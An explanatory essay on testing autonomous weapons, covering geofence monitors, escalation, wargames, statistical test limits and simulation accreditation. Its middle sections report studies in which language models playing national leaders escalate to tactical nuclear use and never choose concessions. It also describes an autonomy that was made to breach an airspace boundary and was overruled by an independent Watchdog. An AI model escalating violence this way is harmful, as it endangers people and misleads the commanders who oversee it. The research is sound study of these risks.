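The easiest fix is to change the target's route. Flying in a straight line, the fictional drone reaches a fence 5 kilometres away in about two minutes. If the truck drives laps, the chase can continue inside the range until the battery runs low, which lets the team check the time and fuel limits but not whether the drone respects an area limit.

Flying more slowly also helps, because at 10 metres a second the same 5 kilometres takes more than eight minutes. A fixed-wing munition might stall at that speed, but the team could run its pursuit software on a small rotor drone. A smaller aircraft isn't necessarily slower, though. Casem's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* describes a 12-foot jet that the Air Force flew as a test aircraft at about 250 knots, which would cover 5 kilometres in under 40 seconds.

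A larger range lets the team see where more of the chases end. If the team moves the fence out to 10 kilometres and four of the six long chases end before reaching it, at most two of the 40 could have passed 20 kilometres, so the upper limit falls from 15 percent to 5. A munition that can fly only 24 kilometres might not need a fence within its reach on a big desert or sea range, but no range is big enough for one that flies for nine hours. Targets also have fewer places to hide in desert or on open water, so the drone will lose and reacquire them less often than it would among houses.

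Thuloweit's *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* reports that TACE, the test system that includes the Watchdog, monitors the commands that the autonomy sends to the autopilot. The team can learn more from each crossing attempt if the drone also records the time left on its pursuit timer. If four seconds remained, the drone would probably have flown another 160 metres. If no timer was running, the team has found a serious fault even without knowing how much farther the drone would have flown.

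The team must also identify which component turned the aircraft back. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* describes an Air Force flight in which testers had programmed the autonomy to break an airspace boundary. Whenever the aircraft got close, the Watchdog disengaged the autonomy and sent the aircraft back to a set point. Sandboxx concludes that the AI "made the right decision", but the events it describes show the Watchdog overruling the AI.

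Nested boundaries make it possible to tell whether the weapon stopped itself or the test's safety device stopped it. The weapon enforces an inner boundary, say at 4 kilometres, and an independent device enforces an outer one at 5. A drone completes its run by turning back at the inner boundary and fails if it reaches the outer one. The gap must leave room to turn. At 40 metres a second and a 30-degree bank, the drone's turning radius is about 280 metres, so a kilometre is plenty. The outer boundary also needs a margin from the edge of the cleared ground. NASA (2020) describes tests in which an independent device called Safeguard cut off drones approaching a boundary, and researchers studied how wind and slowing propellers affected their fall.

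This arrangement lets the team observe whether the drone stays within a limit, instead of estimating how far it would fly without one. That observation is probably more useful to a commander, as long as the fielded weapon has the same inner boundary. Forty successful runs with good navigation and a strong radio link would not test the faults most likely to defeat that boundary. The team should therefore feed the drone a false position in some runs and cut its link halfway through the chase in others. The outer device should rely on its own navigation so that it can stop the drone if the inner boundary fails.

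## Can any live test show whether autonomous weapons would escalate a conflict?

A drone that always turns back at its inner boundary can still start a war if it fires on a rival's patrol boats inside that boundary. Whether the rival fires back depends on its weapons, officers and government, which are not present on a test range.

Range safety limits are only part of the reason a live test cannot show whether autonomous weapons would escalate a conflict. Even if the safety officer removed every limit, a drone would destroy a scrapped hull that belongs to the test team, and nobody would retaliate. To get a real response, the team would have to bomb someone else's vehicle, which would start a conflict.

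Safety measures remove some of the conditions that could lead to escalation. A consent switch slows the drone down, and speed is one of the main reasons people worry about escalation. A cleared range also keeps away foreign ships and aircraft that might react.

Strategists distinguish two kinds of unwanted escalation. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody intended, such as a misfire, and a range test can sometimes expose the fault that caused it. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that the other side takes more seriously than expected. The weapon may be working exactly as specified in that case, so it would pass even a perfect test.

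### The rival's half of the exchange

Suppose that whenever a rival shoots at a force's drones, they shoot back $a$ times on average, and that the rival's drones answer each shot $b$ times. If one of the force's drones fires by mistake, the expected number of shots, including the mistake, is

$$1 + b + ab + ab^2 + a^2b^2 + \dots = \frac{1+b}{1-ab}$$

as long as $ab$ is less than 1. If $ab$ is greater than 1, each round of the exchange is on average larger than the last, until ammunition runs out or someone stops it.

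Testers can estimate $a$ by simulating incoming fire. Say they get 0.8. If the rival's $b$ is 0.5, the mistake leads to an average of 2.5 shots in total. If $b$ is 1.5, then $ab$ is 1.2 and the exchange grows by 20 percent a round. The drone and its test results are the same in both cases.

Real forces don't respond at a constant rate, since leaders may become angrier or more cautious as people die. That makes the rival's half even harder to estimate.

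### How machines could make a conflict worse

Two sets of **rules of engagement**, the orders that say when a force may fire, can each be sensible alone but lead to shooting when the two forces meet. One navy might program its drone boats to point a targeting radar at anything that comes within five kilometres. The other might program its boats to fire at anything that points a targeting radar at them. Each navy could test its own boats for years without any of them firing. Scharre notes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, so neither navy could check in advance how the two sets of rules would interact.

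Autonomous weapons could exchange fire too quickly for people to stop them. If each side's guns answer a shot in two seconds and an officer needs a minute to understand what is happening, the two sides could fire thirty shots between them before she gives an order. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) reports that Chinese scholars call combat too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". It warns that such a war could also be harder to end.

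Machines may also misread signals. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an autonomous weapon on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A soldier might recognize warning shots because they land well ahead of him and the border has been quiet for months. Scharre gives a real example of such judgment. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

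People also misread events. According to Pentagon sources, some of the USS Saratoga's crew mistook a midnight drill for a real attack before the ship's missiles hit the Muavenet in 1992. Autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with officers who are tired and short of information, few of whom have Petrov's judgment.

Finally, **one error can repeat across identical weapons**. Suppose 200 patrol drones run the same software, which mistakes low sun on water for gunfire. A drone tested at noon would pass, but at sunset all 200 might fire within a few minutes. Scharre worries mainly that such a fault would kill many friendly troops. Because the drones would fire at nearly the same time, a rival could also mistake the error for an ordered attack.

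### The stock market crash of May 2010

Scharre and others compare these dangers to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the market, initially traced the crash to an automated program that took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and drove prices down further.

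Researchers have disputed that explanation. In April 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market using automated trading programs. An official at a second regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. If the trader did play a large part, the comparison also covers deliberate manipulation, because an enemy could provoke automated weapons on purpose.

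The comparison between stock markets and war fails in several ways. Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. Scharre points out that a war has no arbiter who can call "time out". Share prices also recovered much of their loss the same afternoon, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

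Other differences make a runaway battle less likely. Selling is an everyday action for a trading program, but a weapon on a quiet border normally holds fire. Weapons also run out of ammunition, and a missile may take minutes to arrive, which gives officers some time to act. Regulators can study how often trading programs cause trouble because the programs interact constantly, but rival autonomous weapons have seldom interacted. The crash is good evidence that separately designed programs can interact badly, but it gives no estimate of how often weapons would.

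### Wargames with autonomous weapons

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for the sides in an imaginary conflict. It lets researchers study situations they can't create. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and contributed to a shift away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

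*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research institute RAND, describes the wargame closest to this question. In the game, people decided how to use autonomous weapons, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which no test of a single weapon would reveal. A commander who switches a fleet to automatic fire, for example, warns a rival that she may not be able to hold it back.

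Rivals might believe such a signal. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Schwartz and Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. If so, a government has an incentive to choose the riskier setting in a crisis, however carefully testers have examined the safer one.

RAND calls its report exploratory. One wargame can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how probable it is. The players also knew which mechanisms they were there to examine, and this may have made them quicker to find escalation.

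CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran another wargame, in which large uncrewed American and Chinese forces met in the South China Sea. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the organizer, Tom Shugart, found that existing rules for avoiding collisions often don't fit uncrewed vessels, such as those that require a lookout to be on duty at all times. The players concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own machines even if China did not.

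*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game in which 107 national security experts faced a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats. They decided whether a new AI weapon could fire automatically, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the same game in place of people.

Here the machine was both a weapon in the scenario and a simulated player. *Human vs. Machine* reports a significant overlap between the experts' and the models' answers, while Payne writes in a summary that the models were significantly more aggressive. Both can be true if the groups agreed on most choices but differed on the most violent ones. The experts' answers are more useful for weapons testing because people would make these decisions in a real crisis. However, the players advised the American side, which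 owned the weapon, and the danger of escalation depends just as much on how China would respond.

### Language models as national leaders

Other studies replace the leaders with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model led eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The researchers tested five models, all now outdated, in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. Each turn, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

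None of the models showed a statistically significant de-escalation from the start to the end of a game, but most of the increases were not statistically significant either. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and some games had sudden jumps that the researchers could not easily predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 percent of its actions. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

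Payne tested three newer models as rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. In each of 329 turns, a model announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do, without seeing its opponent's choice. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

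Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the open-ended and deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Payne's simulation also included random accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only that model was told about the accident. This resembles an autonomous weapon firing by mistake, since the other side sees the shot but not the reason. Twice, an accident turned a severe choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Both times the game ended that turn, so the opponent never had to decide whether the attack had been deliberate.

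*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found more restraint. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put models in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The states avoided war, and did so again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

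League and Dawson suspect that the game's goals, rather than the models, caused the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times and also let the models invent moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's study mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model to find out. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that models may also escalate because they learn from writing about nuclear strategy that covers threats and resolve in much more detail than de-escalation.

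Both explanations may be partly right, but the design of the game clearly matters. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario changed, and human players have done the same. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how two RAND divisions ran political-military games in the 1950s. Players were quick to use nuclear weapons in the mathematicians' version but held back in the social scientists' version, which was more realistic and engaged their emotions.

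Very little of this applies to a drone's target recognizer, which doesn't choose a country's strategy. More of it applies to AI advisers, because commanders may come to approve their proposals with little thought, as Rivera and colleagues warn. But an adviser's influence depends on the person receiving the advice, and games between models don't include that person. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a design that includes people, with AI playing Russia against a NATO team in an Arctic crisis.

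### What a range can still test

Testers can measure how their own weapon responds to a rival's actions, though not how a real rival would behave. To test the response to warning shots, for example, they can fire a remote-controlled gun ahead of an armed drone boat whose own firing circuit is disconnected. They then record whether the boat stops, turns away, requests operator input or issues a command to return fire. They should vary the number and distance of the shots, including a few close enough to look like an attack.

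Role-players can act out surrender signals in front of the unloaded weapon's sensors. Some should be hard to interpret, such as a man who raises one hand because the other is wounded, or three soldiers who surrender while a fourth keeps shooting. Killing people who are trying to surrender is unlawful and gives their comrades a reason to keep fighting.

Ambiguous contacts are harder to score. A surveillance drone might fly straight at the weapon and turn away 300 metres short. Testers can't say whether the weapon should have fired until a commander decides how close such a drone may come. The test can therefore expose a gap in the rules of engagement as well as a fault in the software.

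The most informative test is probably to have two autonomous forces meet with firing disabled. Two teams program their drones separately and keep their rules secret. When a drone's software issues a command to fire, a radio message alerts the other force that it is under fire. Testers can then use the log to count how often one shot leads to another, which gives both $a$ and $b$ for that pair of programs.

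Officers should take part too, with only the information they would have in a crisis. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker. If the drones exchange ten simulated shots in twenty seconds and the first order to stop arrives after forty-five seconds, the officers are too slow to serve as one.

In this test, machines escalate against each other, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim that escalation cannot occur in a live test. But the second team has to guess at the rival's software, and the test involves no governments that have suffered real deaths. Two teams from the same country may also share assumptions that a foreign team would not.

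A commander can still use the results, because she controls $a$. When $a$ is 0.8, an exchange grows if the rival fires back more than 1.25 shots, on average, for each shot it receives. If she lowers $a$ to 0.3, for example by requiring an officer's approval for most return fire, the rival would have to fire back more than 3.3 shots for the exchange to grow. This fits the advice from the South China Sea wargame to adopt safety rules without waiting for China, and testers can check on a range whether the drones follow those rules.

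However, a rival may exploit restraint. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude Sonnet 4 beat the more cautious GPT-5.2 all three times, and Payne writes that GPT-5.2's opponents learned they could safely escalate against it. Drones that rarely shoot back might similarly encourage a rival to come closer or shoot first. The two teams could examine this by letting one study the other's drones for a week before the forces meet.

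## How much can a run of clean tests prove?

A faulty drone can pass a test by luck, so testers repeat the test. In the range example, one clean test lowered an officer's estimate of the chance that the drone was faulty from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. If a faulty drone has a 1-in-100 chance of failing each test, independent of the other tests, sixty clean tests lower the estimate to about 12 percent. Repetition helps, but how much depends on whether the tests resemble the drone's eventual use.

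### The rule of three

Suppose each firing has the same unknown chance $p$ of going wrong, and no firing affects the next. The chance that $n$ firings all go well is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually reject any value of $p$ that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

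For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the number of clean firings. After 60 clean firings, the failure rate could still be as high as 5 percent. A weapon that attacked the wrong object once in every 20 firings on average would have almost a one-in-20 chance of completing all 60 without a mistake. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 clean firings, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. If one firing fails, the team needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

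The 5 percent figure is called a 95 percent upper bound, which means that a worse weapon would have produced a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The term is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the weapon is at least that good.

The rule requires independent, representative trials. Even 30,000 clean passes over the mock village's 40 civilian vehicles would not meet that requirement. For judging how the recognizer handles vehicles it hasn't seen, the sample size is closer to 40, which gives a bound of about 7.5 percent.

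### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers working on aircraft software have faced this problem too. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

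Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, one program's chance of failing on an input dropped from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. At that pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

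The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. This could work for a system that handles one input a day, if a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed saves no time. A weapon's decisions to attack are rarer, so replaying recorded data is more promising, but someone still has to establish whether each decision was right.

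Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer has no other information about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is about even. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have believed the software was that reliable before the test began.

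The best-known calculation of this kind is for driverless cars. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the driverless cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

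These results don't show that weapons are untestable. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could be enough to assess injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads. No one expects a weapon to misidentify only one object in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, partly because sophisticated technology also protects their users from the enemy. Other writers later said the pair had proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence that people can feasibly collect.

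How much a run of clean tests can prove about a drone varies greatly with the behavior, because some behaviors can be tested far more times than others. A team might replay recordings of 30,000 vehicles overnight, but it will never fly 30,000 half-hour chases.

### Using what the team already knows

A team that has spent years designing a drone knows something about it before the first flight. A Bayesian analyst can combine that knowledge with the test results, but needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone has opinions that detailed, so the analyst has to invent part of the prior. If the tests produce few or no failures, the invented part can largely determine the answer.

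**Conservative Bayesian inference** requires much less. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts with a target failure rate $\epsilon$ and the assessor's confidence $\theta$ that the developers have met it. Many priors fit those two numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

Suppose the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is no higher than $p$. If all the trials are clean, the most pessimistic prior has only two possibilities. With probability $\theta$ the failure rate is exactly $\epsilon$, and otherwise it is just above $p$. After $n$ clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

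$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the drone's developers aimed for one misidentification in a million, and the assessor wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

| Confidence, before testing, that the developers met their target | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
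| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the number of trials needed by three quarters compared with the rule of three, while weak evidence increases it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. They needed 69 million miles with 90 percent prior confidence and 476 million with 10 percent, compared with RAND's 275 million. The assessor in the last row needs no tests because the prior already contains the conclusion. Readers of such an analysis should therefore first ask where the prior came from.

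Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simulation, or from verifying simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. The code that turns a drone back at a boundary may be short enough to verify, so high prior confidence could be reasonable for pursuit. It is much harder to justify for a target recognizer, the component that most needs it, so the assessor's prior will usually be weakest there. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operational tests matter more.

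Test records also need to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed detections. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them cautiously. A weapons team should at least record an attack on a bus separately from a failure to detect a tank.

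### Conditions with no trials

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble use. Suppose the team divides the drone's future engagements by the conditions in which they will happen. If $w_i$ is the share of engagements in condition $i$, and $p_i$ is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

$$p = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + w_3p_3 + \dots$$

Now suppose range safety rules limit the team to testing on open ground without civilians, where it completes 30,000 clean trials. The shares in this table are made up.

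| Condition | Share of engagements | Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Most it could add to the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open ground, no civilians | 70% | 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| Civilian traffic | 20% | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| Jamming | 8% | 0 | 100% | 8% |
| Traffic and jamming together | 2% | 0 | 100% | 2% |

The overall failure rate could be as high as 30.007 percent. If the team runs ten times as many trials on open ground, the bound falls to 30.0007 percent. However many it runs there, the bound never drops below 30. But if it runs just 300 clean trials in traffic, with firing disabled, the bound for traffic falls to 1 percent and the overall bound to about 10.2. (The confidence falls a little as well, to at least 90 percent, because two separate bounds now have to hold.)

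The same reasoning applies to the officer's estimate. If the drone's fault shows up only in traffic, a faulty drone passes every test on open ground, so the estimate stays at exactly 20 percent whether there are sixty clean tests or sixty thousand.

The 100 percent in the table means that the trials on open ground can't by themselves rule out any failure rate in traffic. It is not a prediction that the drone will fail every time it meets traffic. Justifying a lower figure requires an argument that open ground and traffic are alike in the ways that matter. That argument is easy to make for the bomb release, which works the same way whoever is driving below, but hard to make for the recognizer, because traffic changes what it has to judge.

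Engineers often test a structure by overloading it. If a bridge holds twice the expected weight, it will almost certainly hold the expected weight. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing software offers no such assurance, because software fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. They wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another.

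The shares can change too, and the enemy controls some of them. If it learns that the drone performs badly under jamming, the 8 percent share could rise to 80 percent.

### When the software changes

Even well-chosen trials lose some of their value after an update. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount. The only way they saw to regain high confidence was to run the new version for a long time without seeing failures from the fix.

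A trend in past failures can't replace a long run of clean tests. Zhao and colleagues applied several statistical models to 528 cases over 51 months in which a human driver took over from a Waymo self-driving car. After checking the models against past results, they estimated that the next takeover would come after about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such estimates are useful for planning tests because takeovers are frequent, but Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on the trend for rare, serious failures. If the latest update had made the software far worse, the estimates wouldn't reflect it until the next failure.

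The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalize from particular tests. Some future systems may also change themselves in the field. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. That vehicle would then differ slightly from the one that was tested, even though nobody had issued an update.

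Some old trials still count after an update, such as fuze tests when only the recognizer has changed. Salako and Muhammad describe extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that give credit for operation before a change, provided that the assessor can support assumptions about how the new version compares with the old. Such assumptions are plausible when the change corrects a time limit in a few lines of code. They are harder to support when a neural network is retrained, because retraining can alter its answers on any picture, including pictures it used to get right. If programmers retrain the recognizer every week, a team that wants 30,000 fresh trials of each version must run almost 4,300 a day.

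### Coverage

Four conditions were enough to show the problem, but a real drone faces far more. **Coverage** is the share of a system's possible operating conditions that its tests have sampled. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces among the factors that matter, and estimates that they could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations.

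If a team describes the battlefield with 15 factors, each with four settings, there are about a billion combinations. With 20 factors there are about 1.1 trillion, and testing them all at one a minute would take about two million years.

A designed experiment makes better use of a small number of tests than changing one factor at a time. The team changes many factors at once in a planned pattern, then separates their effects statistically. With two settings for each of 20 factors, 24 runs can be enough to estimate every factor's main effect. But these estimates are reliable only if the factors mostly act separately. If dusk and a wet tarpaulin hide a tank only in combination, a team using so few runs may miss the problem or attribute it to the wrong factor.

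Combinatorial testing is designed to find such interactions. The team chooses tests so that every pair of settings, such as heavy rain and a livestock truck, occurs at least once. Twenty factors with four settings each produce 3,040 pairs. Since each test includes 190 of them, a few dozen tests can cover them all. This is a very efficient way to find faults that depend on two factors, but it can miss a fault that needs three or more. It also doesn't measure a failure rate, because the team tests rare pairs as much as common ones.

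Neither method can include a factor that nobody thought of or a setting that the range safety officer forbids. Suppose one of the 20 factors is civilian traffic, with the settings none, light, medium and heavy, and the range allows only "none". The team can still cover 92.5 percent of all pairs of settings, but three quarters of the combinations of all 20 factors cannot be tested. A coverage figure should therefore come with a list of what is missing.

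### Do all weapons have this problem?

Armies have always fielded weapons without testing them in every condition. The Department of Defense says this coverage problem is not unique to autonomous systems but is far more difficult for them, because in a traditional system a human operator observes the situation and adjusts.

A soldier decides whether to fire a rifle at a bus, so rifle testers can concentrate on a fairly short list of physical factors, such as temperature, dirt and wear. Tests of an autonomous weapon also have to cover things like buses, tarpaulins and fading light, because these are inputs to the machine itself.

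Nobody tests soldiers in a trillion conditions either, as the officer might point out. Armies trust them because a person who knows what a bus is will usually recognize one in snow. This trust is sometimes misplaced, as the Patriot crews showed in 2003, but it rests on long experience of how people generalize. Armies have less reason to trust a neural network in the same way. The Department of Defense warns that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in their input, so a network's success in sunshine is weaker evidence than a soldier's about how it will perform in snow.

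The officer's objection is reasonable as a point about what standard to set. Requiring no more than one failure in 10,000 may be too strict if people do far worse. Suppose trained soldiers misidentify one vehicle in 100 in a crowded town. To show with 95 percent confidence that a drone does no worse, a team would need about 300 clean trials in similar towns, which is feasible with firing disabled.

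Even then, a drone exactly as good as the soldiers would make at least one mistake in such a test about 95 times in 100. To have an 80 percent chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials, it could misidentify no more than about one vehicle in 1,300. The team could make the test less strict by allowing a few failures and running more trials.

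## How far can simulation replace the missing tests?

A team that can't fly an armed drone over real civilian traffic can simulate the flight thousands of times a night. The results count as evidence only if the simulated traffic is enough like real traffic.

### From pure software to a real drone

In the simplest setup, everything is simulated. The drone's decision software runs on ordinary computers and searches a virtual valley full of tractors, buses and rocket launchers. The test needs no fence, monitor or consent switch, because nobody can get hurt. A chase can last until the simulated fuel runs out, and a simulated crew can hide, flee or shoot back. The simulation restores nearly every condition that a safe live test removes, but only as a programmer modeled it.

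In a **hardware-in-the-loop** test, the drone's flight computer, and sometimes its seeker, sits on a laboratory bench. A simulator feeds it sensor signals and updates the simulated flight in response to its commands. The Air Force Research Laboratory checked its corrected Golden Horde software this way before the bombs flew again. A bench test also lets the team observe behavior that safety limits prevent in live tests, since they can remove the runtime monitor and run the target recognizer at full speed.

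In **mixed live and virtual testing**, a computer adds civilians or enemies to a real drone's flight over a cleared range, much as the Johns Hopkins Stimulator added vehicles. Engineers call the full version "live, virtual and constructive". Live means real people with real equipment, virtual means real people in simulators, and constructive means that a computer controls everyone. A drone over an empty range in Wales could react to a jet whose pilot is in a simulator in the south of England.

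The team can add a simulated bus in two ways. It can add the bus to the drone's list of tracked objects, which tests what the drone decides to do but bypasses the camera and the recognizer. It can also insert an image of the bus into the camera feed, which tests the recognizer too, as long as the recognizer responds to the image as it would to a real bus. The first method is enough for most tests of pursuit, but a test of misidentification needs the second.

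In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs set out a sequence of tests that moves from simulation to live flight. They work for QinetiQ, a British company that runs test ranges for the Ministry of Defence and so has a commercial interest in such tests. The tests start with software alone, then feed it live data from other aircraft, with all its irregularities. Next the autonomous aircraft flies while crewed jets stay in simulators, and range staff direct the jets' pilots as if they were in the air. Later the jets fly too, in separate airspace, and the separation shrinks as confidence grows.

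When Figueiredo and his colleagues wrote in 2019, QinetiQ had approval only to send data from the live range to the simulation. They expected that sending data the other way would need case-by-case approval. This caution is sensible, because bad simulated data could steer a real aircraft into a collision.

| Setup | What is real | Conditions it restores | What is still modeled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
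| Software alone | The decision software | Bystanders, long chases, strike effects, an enemy who reacts | Everything else |
| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer, perhaps the seeker | Behavior beyond the monitor's limits, at full processing speed | Scenery, flight, other people |
| Real drone, simulated others | The whole drone, plus wind and weather | Bystanders and a reacting enemy, during real flight | How those people look and behave |
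| Real drone and real crewed aircraft, kept apart | The other crews as well | Human reactions | The close encounter itself |

Mixed testing still can't accommodate long chases, because the real drone has to stay inside a safety boundary. The team has to test these chases on the bench or in software alone.

### How a simulation gets approved

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows testers to simulate scenarios that they can't create live because of safety, scale or another constraint they can defend. Before the results count, the simulation needs verification that it was built as intended, validation that it matches the real world closely enough for its stated purpose, and accreditation, an official decision to accept it for that purpose.

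The process starts with the simulation's intended use. For the fictional drone, this might be "estimate how often the drone selects a civilian vehicle in light traffic by day". The agency responsible for the operational test then writes down how accurate the simulation must be and how much uncertainty is acceptable. Setting these requirements first makes it harder for a team to pick a standard that its simulation already meets.

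Next, the team chooses what to compare and under which conditions. It has to say how much of the operating envelope the live data will cover, and list anything missing from the simulation that could change the results.

To check the simulation against live tests, the team predicts the result of a test, runs it, corrects the simulation and predicts again. Data used to build or tune the simulation can't also validate it, because the simulation could match that data and still predict new tests poorly.

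The team also needs enough live data to detect a difference between the simulation and the live results. Suppose the simulation predicts that the drone will select the wrong vehicle on 5 percent of passes, and the drone does so on 2 of 20 live passes, or 10 percent. If the prediction were right, two or more errors would still occur about 26 percent of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the simulation is wrong. Ten errors in 100 passes is the same rate, but if the prediction were right, ten or more would occur less than 3 percent of the time, and the team should start looking for what is wrong with the simulation.

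The Department of Defense divides uncertainty into two kinds. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks with more simulation runs. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant error, such as simulated truck engines that are always five degrees too cool, and more runs do not reduce it.

Accreditation comes last and covers only the stated use, in the part of the envelope the team has validated. If the drone's simulation were accredited for light traffic by day, it would need more work before anyone used it for a crowded market at night. Programs overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must have the accreditation before the official runs unless the director grants a waiver.

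### The circularity

The team most needs simulation for conditions where it has no live data, but it would need those data to validate the simulation. If range rules forbid flying an armed drone over a crowded street, for example, nobody can compare the simulated result with a real one.

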